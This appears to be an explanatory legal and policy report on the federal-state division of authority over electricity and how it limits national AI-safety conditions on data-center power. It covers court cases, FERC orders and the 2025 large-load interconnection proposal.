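# Federal and state jurisdiction over electricity as a limit on national data-center conditions in the United States

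## Who decides whether a data center gets electricity?

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity in the United States between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates the transmission of power across state lines and its sale to companies that resell it. State commissions regulate the utilities that sell power to homes and businesses, and states mostly decide where companies may build power plants. A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that cools them. States usually regulate its power purchases, because it buys electricity to use rather than to resell. This complicates any plan for the federal government to impose a safety condition on electricity, meaning a duty about how a company secures, tests or runs artificial intelligence (AI) that the company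 must accept to get power or a site.

Policymakers are drawn to electricity as a checkpoint because AI companies need so much of it in one place and must request it years in advance. The Congressional Research Service, in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), advised Congress that access to reliable electricity may be the main physical limit on data center expansion. In some regions, developers wait as long as seven years to bring a new site online, according to *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A developer who has waited years has good reason to accept a condition rather than start again elsewhere, and nobody can hide a connection of several hundred megawatts from the utility that supplies it. But electricity is a crude checkpoint, because a meter records how much power a site draws, which is weak evidence of what its computers are doing.

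### The parts of the grid and their regulators

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage lines transmit it over long distances, and low-voltage lines distribute it to most homes and businesses. Retail supply is the business of selling that electricity to its final users and billing them for it. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, trace the regulation of retail supply to the early 1900s, when states granted each utility a monopoly in a defined territory. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there and get its rates approved by a state regulator.

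Most utilities at that time owned everything from the power plant to the meter. Late in the 20th century, federal and state policy opened generation to competition in much of the country, while the wires remained monopolies. Across large regions, a single grid operator now runs the transmission system and the wholesale market for many utilities. The biggest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM is not a government agency. It operates under a tariff, a document on file with FERC that sets out its rates, terms and conditions.

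| Part of the system | Who runs it | Who regulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Utilities and independent power companies | States decide on plants and their sites; FERC regulates wholesale sales of the output |
| Transmission | Utilities that own the lines, often with a grid operator | FERC regulates the rates and terms of interstate service; states mostly decide where lines go |
| Distribution | The local utility | State or local regulators |
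| Retail supply | The local utility or, in some states, a competing supplier | State or local regulators |

A wholesale sale is a sale to someone who will resell the power, and a retail sale is a sale to the customer who uses it. Steel mills, refineries and data centers are therefore all retail customers under state oversight, however much power they consume, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The same electricity can be sold both ways within seconds. FERC's rules govern a utility's purchase of power in PJM's market, and the state commission's rules govern the utility's sale of that power to a data center. The data center's retail bill includes the costs that FERC regulates.

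Data centers most commonly buy electricity from the local utility, and Lawson and colleagues expect most developers to keep preferring this arrangement. A data center can also sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid while the data center draws power from the grid in a separate transaction. Or it can build or buy its own plant and take power without using the utility's grid. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data center capacity was to use such plants, but only about 2 percent of that private generation was running by mid-2026.

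### The Attleboro gap and the 1935 statute

The boundary between wholesale and retail began with a contract dispute. In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company, across the border in Massachusetts, with all the electricity it needed for twenty years at a specified basic rate. Narragansett delivered the current at the state line. Attleboro carried it to its own station, sold it to local customers and dismantled its generating plant. In 1924, after its costs had risen, Narragansett filed a higher rate that would apply only to Attleboro. The Rhode Island commission found that Narragansett was losing money on Attleboro while earning a fair return on its other customers, and put the new rate into effect.

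In *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Rhode Island had no power to raise the rate Narragansett charged Attleboro. The justices looked to two earlier gas cases. They had let New York set the price of Pennsylvania gas that a pipeline company sold directly to consumers, because supplying local consumers is a local business. They had refused to let Missouri set the price of gas that a pipeline company sold to distributors for resale, because that sale was part of an unbroken interstate chain. The majority thought Attleboro's contract was like the Missouri sale. Rhode Island's order therefore directly burdened interstate commerce, which the Constitution forbids states to do, even when they have good local reasons. If Rhode Island could raise the rate to protect Narragansett's customers, Massachusetts could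 by the same logic cut it to protect Attleboro's. Any regulation would have to come from "the power vested in Congress."

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He considered the problem local because Narragansett had over 70,000 customers in Rhode Island and sold less than 3 percent of its output to Attleboro. He also pointed out that Congress had passed no law that conflicted with the state's order. Under the majority's ruling, states could not regulate such sales, and no federal agency had the authority to. Lawyers call this the Attleboro gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025) describes how Congress filled it eight years later, in 1935, by giving the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales. In 1977 Congress created FERC and moved most of that work to it.

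FERC usually acts under sections 205 and 206 of the Federal Power Act. Section 205 requires utilities to file their rates for services under FERC's jurisdiction, and those rates must be "just and reasonable." Section 206 lets FERC review an existing rate or practice, either after a complaint or on its own initiative, and set a replacement if it fails that test or is unduly discriminatory.

Section 201 marks out how far those tools reach. Its text appears in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*. In section 201(a), Congress declared federal regulation of interstate transmission and wholesale sales necessary in the public interest, but extended it "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States." Section 201(b)(1) then makes the grant. FERC gets the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce, the sale of electric energy at wholesale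 in interstate commerce, and the facilities used for either. The Act does not apply to "any other sale of electric energy," apart from some specific exceptions, and that phrase takes in the sale to a data center. Section 201(b)(1) also puts four kinds of facility outside FERC's jurisdiction, unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise elsewhere in the Act:

- facilities used to generate electricity;
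- facilities used in local distribution;
- facilities used only for transmission within one state;
- facilities that transmit electricity which the transmitter itself consumes entirely, such as a private line from a company's own plant to its own servers.

Courts have ruled many times since 1935 on how strictly this wording limits FERC. Congress chose that limit. *Attleboro* restricted the states but left Congress free to act, and the Congressional Research Service considers that, because the grid is now national and interconnected, regulating it would almost certainly fall within Congress's constitutional powers. FERC, however, can regulate only what Congress has told it to regulate.

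Section 201(f) further narrows federal jurisdiction. It exempts federal agencies, states, cities and other public bodies from this part of the Act unless a provision specifically names them. Since 2005 it has also exempted many electric cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers. A cooperative is exempt if it borrows under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 or sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. Some provisions still apply to exempt bodies, including the one on mandatory reliability standards.

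This exemption could matter a good deal for data centers. Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024) reported an estimate that 60 percent of the state's forecast growth in demand would come in cooperatives' territories. Not all cooperatives are exempt. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) directed PJM and its transmission owners to defend or change their rules for large new customers. It required an answer from Old Dominion Electric Cooperative but not from East Kentucky Power Cooperative or Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative, which FERC treated as exempt. FERC can still review what exempt owners charge through PJM's tariff. A single customer could also change a cooperative's status. A 500-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours,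 enough to push a cooperative without a federal loan past the sales threshold.

### One 500-megawatt campus, approval by approval

Suppose a company wants to build a campus of that size in northern Virginia and buy its power from Dominion Energy, an investor-owned utility in PJM. At full load, the campus would use a little over 2 percent of the electricity that all U.S. data centers consumed in 2024. The approvals come in roughly this order, though several run in parallel.

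1. Zoning. The county decides whether a data center may stand on the land. This can be the end of the project. According to a presentation posted by the Central Pines Regional Council, a North Carolina planning body, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, turned down a 600-megawatt data center in 2024 and settled for a version of about 100 megawatts, which the owner could build "by right," meaning without special permission. In March 2025 the board voted to end by-right data centers for good. The federal government normally has no part in this decision unless the site is on federal land.

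2. The service agreement. The company asks Dominion for service and negotiates the terms. A utility with a monopoly cannot simply turn a customer away, but how long it may keep one waiting is less clear. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditor recommended amending state law to clarify that utilities may delay service when the grid or the supply of power cannot support it, but may not deny it, as Prince William County (2024) noted in a summary of the auditor's findings. Negotiations can go badly. Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*, reported a developer's accusation that ComEd, a PJM utility in Illinois, had used its monopoly power to quash a data center.

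3. The retail rate. Virginia's State Corporation Commission sets what the campus pays. In November 2025 it approved a new rate class for customers that demand 25 megawatts or more, effective January 1, 2027, as reported in WYDaily's *SCC Creates New Class for Large-Scale Energy Users* (2025). Data center operators must also commit to a 14-year contract, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*. A state commission can evidently attach quite demanding terms to retail service, at least where the terms concern who pays for the grid.

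4. The grid study. Someone has to work out whether the transmission system can carry another 500 megawatts. In PJM the utility that owns the local lines generally does this for its own retail customers, and PJM carries out further studies. The campus is not PJM's customer. Dominion is the "eligible customer," the party entitled to buy transmission service under PJM's tariff, and it takes that service on the campus's behalf. FERC claims exclusive authority over how the study of transmission service works, because the study determines which upgrades end up in transmission rates. In June 2026 it found that PJM's tariff had no study provisions written for large loads, and said that the tariff appeared to be unlawful for that reason.

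5. Upgrades. If the study shows that the grid needs new lines or substations, Dominion plans the local ones. Other parties can comment through PJM's committees, and PJM checks only that the project does no harm to the wider system. The state normally decides where a new line may go. FERC regulates the rates that recover the cost, and for a local project the customers in Dominion's transmission zone share it. A larger reliability project can become regional, in which case PJM spreads half the cost across its zones by their share of demand and half by a measure of how much each zone uses the new facility. The sums are large. Buckeye, a utility group that opposed having other customers carry these costs, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's zone, most of it from data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

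6. Any new power plant. Dominion may be able to serve the campus from existing plants and market purchases. If it needs a new plant, the state decides on the plant and its site, and PJM studies the plant's connection to the grid under rules that FERC has set since 2003. A nuclear plant would also need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a private hydroelectric plant would need one from FERC. The campus's own backup generators may require an air permit, which in Virginia the state issues under the federal Clean Air Act.

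The campus does not get a federal permit to use electricity at any step in this sequence. In the last three steps, FERC regulates the utility, the grid operator and the power plant, which affects the data center mainly through delays or charges. FERC acknowledged in June 2026 that states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the customer's project. As the law firm White & Case observed, FERC did not claim any new jurisdiction over the customer's interconnection, which is its physical and contractual connection to the grid.

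Section 212 of the Act also bars FERC from forcing a utility to carry another seller's power to a retail customer, according to the U.S. Code. The same section prohibits federal orders that conflict with state laws on utilities' retail territories. FERC could not, for example, order Dominion to deliver a rival's electricity to a company as a reward for meeting an AI safety standard.

### Three sample conditions

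What Washington can require depends a lot on what exactly it wants to require. Three sample conditions cover a useful range.

- Condition A is a security standard for buildings that hold model weights. The weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The standard might cover guards, staff vetting and access to the site's computer network.
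- Condition B is independent testing. Before a company starts a large training run or releases a model, an outside evaluator would have to test its models.
- Condition C is a power cutoff. The site would have to install equipment that lets a designated authority disconnect it, and the company would have a duty to keep that equipment working and accept the cut.

Condition A attaches to a particular building with an address and an electricity account. Condition B is less tied to any one site, since a company can train a model on one campus and run it on a dozen others, in different states and under different utilities. Condition C is the closest to what electricity regulators already do. In January 2026 FERC accepted rules from the Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, for new loads of at least 50 megawatts connected above 69 kilovolts, and for smaller ones at lower voltages. The utility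 or other market participant that registers such a load must give the transmission operator a way to disconnect it remotely. It must also supply real-time data on the load and generally keep changes in demand to 20 megawatts a minute or less.

The Southwest Power Pool wanted that switch to protect the grid. Condition C would use similar hardware to cut off a site because of what its AI was doing, even if the grid was in no difficulty. Not every grid operator can single out such a site today. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, shared a concern that PJM cannot cut the load of data centers specifically, according to Bloomberg Law's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*.

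## Where have the courts drawn the line between federal and state power?

Whether FERC could impose any of the three conditions depends first on how courts have read the Federal Power Act. They have enforced its ban on federal regulation of retail sales fairly strictly, but they have also let FERC regulate much that is closely related to those sales and changes how retail customers behave.

### Wholesale and retail sales

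In the 1950s the city of Colton, California, bought all its electricity from Southern California Edison, a utility that sold power only within the state. The city used some and resold most to thousands of homes and businesses. California's utility commission regulated the price Edison charged, and after it approved a second increase, Colton asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to take over. Some of Edison's power came from Hoover Dam and Davis Dam, and the federal commission's experts traced it to Colton. For 1955, they counted Hoover power in the city's supply in 1,338 of 2,065 hours.

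A federal appeals court sided with California anyway. Congress had limited federal regulation in section 201(a) to matters that states cannot regulate, and the judges thought the Constitution allowed California to regulate this sale because no other state had a real interest in it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Power Commission v. Southern California Edison Co.* (1964), treating section 201(a) as a general statement of policy that could not override the specific grant of power in section 201(b). The federal commission therefore had authority over every interstate wholesale sale that Congress had not expressly exempted, and courts did not have to weigh the national interest in each one.

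That ruling expanded federal power, but the same reasoning also protects state power. The Supreme Court quoted one of its own earlier gas cases, which found a sharp division between sales for resale and sales for use, with no exceptions for "particular uses, quantities or otherwise." A data center's purchase is therefore still retail, even if the country has a strong interest in what its computers do.

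### Bundled and unbundled transmission

For most of the 20th century, customers paid their utility a single charge for electricity and its delivery, an arrangement called bundled service. In unbundled service, customers pay for electricity and transmission separately and may buy them from different companies.

The distinction became important in 1996, when FERC found that utilities were using their control of transmission lines to shut out competing power sellers. In Order No. 888, it required utilities to offer wholesale transmission to everyone on the same terms they gave themselves. FERC applied a similar rule to unbundled retail transmission where a state required it or a utility chose to offer it, but not to bundled retail transmission.

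In *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected two opposing objections. New York and other states argued that FERC had gone too far, because delivering power to a retail customer is part of a retail transaction. Enron, then a large energy trader, argued that FERC had not gone far enough.

The justices were unanimous on unbundled transmission. They read section 201(b) as giving FERC separate authority over transmission and sales, and as limiting only the authority over sales to wholesale transactions. Outside Alaska, Hawaii and most of Texas, electricity that enters the grid joins a pool that constantly moves across state lines. FERC could therefore regulate its transmission even when the buyer was a retail customer, while New York kept control of the retail sale of the energy.

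The justices split six to three on bundled service. FERC had explained that it did not need to regulate the transmission part of bundled sales to fix the wholesale market, and that trying to do so would raise difficult questions of jurisdiction. The majority accepted those reasons without deciding whether FERC could regulate bundled transmission. It added that if FERC found undue discrimination in the retail market, section 206 would require a remedy, which might well include such regulation. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters on this point, thought FERC had jurisdiction over all interstate transmission and had not adequately explained why it held back.

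The question is still open, and it matters for data centers because many buy power and delivery from a local utility as one package. A federal rule on the transmission part would revive the dispute that the majority avoided in 2002. It would be much easier to judge a federal rule on the price of the energy, because every justice agreed that states regulate that sale.

### Local delivery

In Order No. 888, FERC listed seven signs that a line belongs to local distribution rather than transmission:

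- it is close to retail customers;
- it is mostly radial, meaning that it branches outward rather than forming a network;
- power flows in and rarely, if ever, flows out;
- the power does not travel on to another market;
- customers use the power within a fairly small area;
- meters measure the flow where the line meets the transmission system;
- the voltage is lower.

FERC later tried to go around its own test and lost. A Midwestern grid operator had filed a tariff under which retail customers could take local distribution service on federal terms. Detroit Edison, a Michigan utility, feared that customers would use the tariff to escape state charges for "stranded costs," which are investments a utility made in the expectation of keeping its customers. The D.C. Circuit's *Detroit Edison Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2003) threw out FERC's approval of the tariff. (The D.C.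 Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to FERC's orders.)

FERC argued that the lines in question fell under federal jurisdiction because they carried both wholesale and retail power. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had excluded facilities "used in local distribution," and that FERC was trying to add the word "exclusively" to that phrase. FERC also argued that retail customers could use the tariff only if their state had opened its market or the utility had volunteered the service. The court found no legal support for the idea that a state gives up its authority over local delivery in either case. This could matter for a safety condition, because a utility cannot bring a duty within FERC's jurisdiction by agreeing to put it in a federal tariff.

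A data center also cannot leave state jurisdiction just by connecting at high voltage. FERC affirmed in Order No. 888 that states have authority over the service of delivering power to its final users, even where there is no identifiable local distribution equipment. The D.C. Circuit later explained that, without this authority, a large industrial customer could avoid stranded costs by wiring its plant directly to the transmission system and lowering the voltage itself.

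### Connecting a power plant

FERC fared better in court when it regulated a transaction rather than the wires. In 2003 it required utilities to use a standard agreement when connecting generators larger than 20 megawatts, so that they could not favor their own plants. Because some of those generators would connect to lines that also served local customers, utilities and state regulators argued that FERC was taking control of local distribution, as it had tried to do in *Detroit Edison*.

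In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that FERC could set the terms of a generator's interconnection with a utility, even if the utility then had to make physical changes to equipment that FERC does not regulate. FERC's rule applied only when the generator was connecting to sell power at wholesale, over a line that a federal tariff already covered. The court reasoned that an interconnection is a relationship between parties, distinct from the equipment that links them. On similar grounds, the court let FERC regulate a private utility's share of a facility when a state or other exempt public body owned the rest.

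A data center without a generator or battery that feeds the grid makes no wholesale sales, so this ruling does not by itself give FERC authority over its connection.

### Practices that directly affect wholesale rates

Beyond the sale and transmission of power, FERC's authority under Section 206 extends to practices "affecting" wholesale and transmission rates. Read literally, "affecting" would cover almost anything, since the price of steel affects the cost of building a power plant and therefore the price of its electricity. The Supreme Court set a limit in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (*EPSA*, 2016).

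The case concerned demand response, in which grid operators pay retail customers to use less electricity when demand is high. FERC's Order No. 745 required operators to pay the same price for these cuts as they paid generators for power. In 2014 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the order down, calling it direct regulation of the retail market. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to two in January 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association*.

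Four years later the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2020) restated the reasoning in *EPSA* as a test with three steps:

1. Does the practice directly affect wholesale rates?
2. Has FERC regulated something that Congress left to the states, such as retail sales?
3. Would the outcome conflict with the Act's core purposes of holding down prices and improving reliability in the wholesale market?

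Demand response clearly had a direct effect on wholesale rates. Suppose a grid operator is short by 100 megawatts and the next available generator charges $200 per megawatt-hour. If a factory offers to cut its use by 100 megawatts for $150 per megawatt-hour, accepting the offer lowers the market price. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, required a direct effect because FERC's authority might otherwise extend to "near-infinite breadth," SCOTUSblog reported.

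The challengers' better argument was that FERC was "effectively" regulating the retail rate. Suppose the factory pays its utility $100 for a megawatt-hour and could earn $150 by not using it. An economist would count the lost payment as a cost, so using that power now costs the factory $250. The Court used a narrower definition, quoted in Troutman Energy Report's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds FERC Order No. 745* (2016), under which setting a retail rate means establishing how much money a consumer hands over in exchange for power. The factory still hands over $100, and the state still sets that amount. When FERC regulates the wholesale market in order to improve it, the effect on retail rates does not matter, however large.

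Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. He argued that because these customers do not resell electricity, a rule about how much they buy is a rule about retail sales. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but the challengers conceded that states could not regulate wholesale demand response either, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2016) noted, so the practice would have had no regulator. The majority thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this result in a statute meant to keep prices down and power flowing.

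*EPSA* gives FERC only limited support because the payments went to customers who volunteered to take part in a wholesale market. FERC did not order any factory to cut its use. Such an order would be much closer to regulating retail sales and would need some other legal basis.

### Batteries on local lines

The 2020 case tested how far FERC's authority under *EPSA* extended when states objected. FERC had told grid operators to open their markets to batteries and other storage, including storage on local distribution lines or customers' premises, and had refused to let states opt out. With demand response, FERC had let state regulators keep their retail customers out of the wholesale programs, and the Supreme Court had praised this as "cooperative federalism." The D.C. Circuit held that this praise did not require FERC to give states a veto.

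State regulators pointed out that a home battery can reach the wholesale market only over lines the state controls, and argued that this control let states refuse access. The judges replied that FERC had regulated who may take part in the wholesale market, not the lines themselves. States could still impose safety and reliability requirements, require permits, and make a battery owner choose between state and federal markets. They could not bar batteries from the wholesale market, even through the terms of retail service.

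The D.C. Circuit compared federal and state power over electricity to "uneven playing fields." FERC may regulate the wholesale market in ways that strongly affect retail customers, but states may not use their retail powers to regulate the wholesale market. But the court ruled on FERC's orders in general and left states free to challenge how FERC applied them to a particular state law.

They also noted that the Act's exception for powers it grants elsewhere covers generating plants and distribution lines, but did not apply to the retail sales at issue in *EPSA*.

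### When a state intrudes on the federal side

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The main recent example in electricity began around 2009, when Maryland's regulators worried that too few companies were building power plants in the state. PJM pays plant owners, through a capacity auction, to have generation available three years later. New plants could get a stable price for their first three years. Maryland asked FERC to extend that period to ten years, and FERC refused because the extension would favor new plants over existing ones.

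Maryland then chose a company called CPV to build a gas-fired plant and required the companies that supply the state's retail customers to sign a 20-year contract with CPV. CPV would sell its capacity in PJM's auction, and the contract guaranteed it a set price only if PJM accepted its bid. At a hypothetical contract price of $100, the suppliers would pay CPV $30 if the auction price was $70, and they would recover that money from their customers. If the auction price was $120, CPV would pay the suppliers $20.

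In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC* (2016), all eight justices then on the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Maryland's program. FERC had approved the auction as the only way to set the price for these sales, and Maryland had guaranteed CPV a different price for them. The justices accepted that encouraging new power plants was a legitimate goal, but held that Maryland could not pursue it by adjusting a wholesale rate. A state law can still be valid if it affects the wholesale market incidentally, because its validity depends on what it targets.

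The Supreme Court ruled narrowly against Maryland because the state had made the payments depend on a sale in the federal auction. It did not rule against tax incentives, land grants, direct subsidies, state-owned plants or a return to traditional regulation. The justices also relied on two cases from the 1980s, in which states had stopped utilities from recovering the full cost of wholesale power through retail rates. A state commission can decide how to divide costs among its retail customers, but it cannot declare a wholesale price unreasonable after FERC has approved it.

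*Hughes* would probably not prevent a state from requiring a data center to guard its server rooms as a condition of retail service, because that requirement would not change wholesale rates. But if the state guaranteed power plants a higher price for their auction sales whenever they supplied an approved data center, it would be changing wholesale rates, which *Hughes* held Maryland could not do.

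### What *Loper Bright* changes

For 40 years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule even when FERC was interpreting the limits of its own jurisdiction.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has expertise and has held the view consistently, but they no longer have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

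The end of *Chevron* deference probably does not unsettle much of the existing boundary, because FERC won several of its most important cases without needing deference. In *New York v. FERC*, the justices found the text on unbundled transmission clear. Kagan and Scalia both called the statute clear in *EPSA*, the New York Times reported, although they disagreed about its meaning. In the storage case, the D.C. Circuit noted that it did not need to defer. In *Detroit Edison*, FERC lost even with deference. The ruling on generator interconnection did start from *Chevron*, but the justices said in *Loper Bright* that they were not reopening earlier decisions merely because courts had relied on *Chevron*.

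Congress can give an agency discretion, and the phrase "just and reasonable" leaves FERC a lot of it. Courts still uphold FERC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

*Loper Bright* matters most for new claims of authority. In 2000, for example, the D.C. Circuit held that a regulator could reasonably treat bundled retail transmission either as interstate transmission or as part of a retail sale, and deferred to FERC's choice, as the Supreme Court recounted in 2002. A court today would have to decide which reading is better, and might well pick the one that favors federal power, as Justice Thomas and two colleagues did. But FERC could no longer defend attaching an unfamiliar duty to electricity service, such as a rule about how a company tests its AI models, by showing that an unclear phrase might allow it.

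The White House now has more influence over whether FERC tries to impose a safety condition on data centers. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended the protection that kept presidents from removing members of agencies like FERC without cause, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). A president who wants such a condition could replace commissioners who refuse to adopt it. The new commissioners would still be bound by the same statute, and courts would not have to defer to their interpretation of it.

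### Data centers in the appeals courts

No appeals court appears to have ruled yet on how this boundary applies to large data centers. The closest case involved the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which supplied an Amazon data center on the plant's side of its grid connection. Talen Energy, the plant's owner, wanted to raise the supply limit from 300 to 480 megawatts. FERC rejected the amended agreement in 2024 because PJM had not shown why its standard terms were inadequate, Utility Dive reported. Two utilities had claimed that the change could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers.

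Talen asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse the decision. Talen's lawyers wrote that FERC's orders rested on "a series of fundamental legal errors," according to E&E News' *Talen urges court to reverse FERC order on nuclear power*. But in June 2025 Talen's new contract with Amazon replaced the arrangement. FERC then told the court that the case was moot because there was no longer a live dispute to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Updated Amazon Nuclear Power Deal Moots Lawsuit, FERC Argues* (2025). Even a ruling in Talen's favor might have clarified little about retail jurisdiction, since FERC had rejected the agreement for departing from PJM's standard terms.

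FERC's orders on PJM may produce a clearer test. In December 2025 FERC claimed jurisdiction over the connection of generators that serve data centers on the same site, and over the interstate transmission service that an eligible customer uses to supply them. It declined to settle every question about connecting retail customers and left the terms of retail sales to the states, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026 it upheld its finding that PJM's tariff was too unclear to be lawful, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Opponents may now be able to challenge those orders in court, the National Law Review noted.

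### A procedure for testing a condition

These cases suggest asking the following questions, in order, about any condition that relies on FERC's ordinary authority over rates and transmission. FERC's reliability powers come from a different part of the Act and need a separate analysis.

1. What does the condition directly regulate? If it sets the price or terms of a retail sale, or of local delivery to a retail customer, FERC cannot impose it. The customer's size and the utility's consent make no difference.
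2. Does it regulate interstate transmission or a wholesale sale? If so, FERC has jurisdiction, though it must still show that the condition is just and reasonable. If the transmission is part of a bundled retail sale, the Supreme Court has left the question open.
3. If it regulates some other practice, does that practice directly affect wholesale or transmission rates? A payment inside a wholesale market does. A practice that affects rates only through a long chain of other business decisions does not.
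4. If a state imposes the condition, what is the state's target? It may not change a wholesale rate that FERC has approved or decide who can take part in a wholesale market. Incidental effects on that market are usually acceptable.
5. If the statute is unclear at any of these points, which reading would a judge find best without deferring to FERC?

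## Does the federal energy regulator control a data center's connection to the grid?

FERC claims control over the transmission service that a utility needs to supply a data center, but not over the data center's connection to the grid. In October 2025, the energy secretary asked it to claim control over the connection too. FERC has used its claim over transmission to press for demanding terms, including equipment that can shut a site off remotely, while leaving retail service to the states.

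### The energy secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a letter and an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking," an early step toward a regulation. Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the secretary propose rules on matters within FERC's jurisdiction, but FERC decides whether to adopt them. In the letter, Wright (2025) asked for final action by April 30, 2026, which is very fast for a major FERC rule.

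Wright wanted FERC to standardize how customers of 20 megawatts or more connect directly to the interstate transmission system. FERC's 2003 rules for connecting power plants start at about the same size, and Wright was in effect asking for similar rules for customers. A slide presentation, PJM's *Ensuring the Timely and Orderly Interconnection of Large Loads* (2025), summarized his proposal as 14 principles. They dealt with queues, costs and reliability rather than with what a data center does with its computers. White & Case picked out three:

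- utilities should use standard deposits for grid studies;
- they should study large customers and power plants together, because putting the two close to each other can reduce the need for new lines;
- the new customer should pay 100 percent of the cost of the grid upgrades it requires.

Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically regulated customer connections, according to Wright & Talisman's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). But he argued that FERC's authority over interstate transmission covered any large customer that connected directly to the transmission system. His other arguments, listed in JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025), closely follow the three-step test from *EPSA*: large connections directly affect wholesale rates, states would still regulate retail sales and choose where data centers go,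 and any other reading would defeat the Act's core purposes.

Data centers' effect on rates is easy to see. PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers would account for 30 of them. It is harder to determine whether connecting a retail customer is part of retail service, which Congress left to the states.

### The states' objections and the supporters' replies

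Nearly 200 companies, agencies and groups filed comments, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. Large customers and power plant developers generally wanted FERC to act quickly. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, reported that all 19 state commissions that filed comments thought federal control of these connections would or could intrude on state authority over retail rates and service.

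They mainly argue that a data center buys power to use it, so connecting the data center is part of serving a retail customer. The Nebraska Power Review Board (2025) called service to large loads "inherently retail service," whatever the voltage of the line. NASUCA (2025), the national association of consumer advocates, similarly told FERC that Wright was asking the commission to regulate something it had never regulated, and quoted Supreme Court decisions that describe a "bright line" between federal and state authority.

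State regulators also had practical objections. NARUC's *Resolution Urging the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) endorsed timely connections for large customers, but NARUC warned that a federal rule might lead to long legal disputes, which would delay those connections. In later comments, NARUC argued that data centers raise different problems in different states, and that federal regulation would make it harder for each state to adapt.

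Supporters replied that the existing process was failing. SEIA (2025), the solar industry's trade group, wanted a standard national process because companies were building AI infrastructure much faster than the generation needed to supply it. Oracle told FERC that getting enough energy was one of the most significant and widespread delays it faced in choosing data center sites.

The best argument for a federal role came from a state, Kansas, which had required large customers to make minimum payments toward transmission costs. Its commission told FERC that the requirement protected other retail customers from some costs, but not from the cost of regional lines that planners had approved for data centers that never opened. Those costs pass through transmission rates, which only FERC can change.

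Some commenters took positions in between. R Street (2025), a free-market think tank, did not dispute that FERC had the authority Wright described, but doubted that FERC should use it this way. The Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent households in Pennsylvania and Delaware, supported federal regulation of the transmission and wholesale aspects as long as states could still connect large customers to local distribution lines. PJM (2025) thought a federal process "warrants further exploration" and asked FERC to respect the work PJM was already doing with its members and the states.

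Past court decisions do not settle the dispute. *New York v. FERC* supports Wright's theory, but the 2007 ruling on generator connections covered only plants that sell at wholesale, and FERC itself has accepted that states regulate delivery to final users. Since courts no longer defer to FERC on such questions, a national rule based on Wright's theory would have been legally risky.

### Data centers beside power plants

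FERC was already working on a narrower version of the problem. Some data centers are co-located with a power plant, meaning they connect on the plant's side of its link to the grid, as Amazon's did at Susquehanna. In February 2025 FERC opened a proceeding on PJM's co-location rules, and on December 18 it ruled that PJM's tariff was unlawful because the rules were not clear or consistent enough.

A co-located data center gets its power from a neighboring power plant. FERC found that all co-located customers still benefit from two grid services, even when they draw no energy from the grid, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. One is regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance. The other is black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

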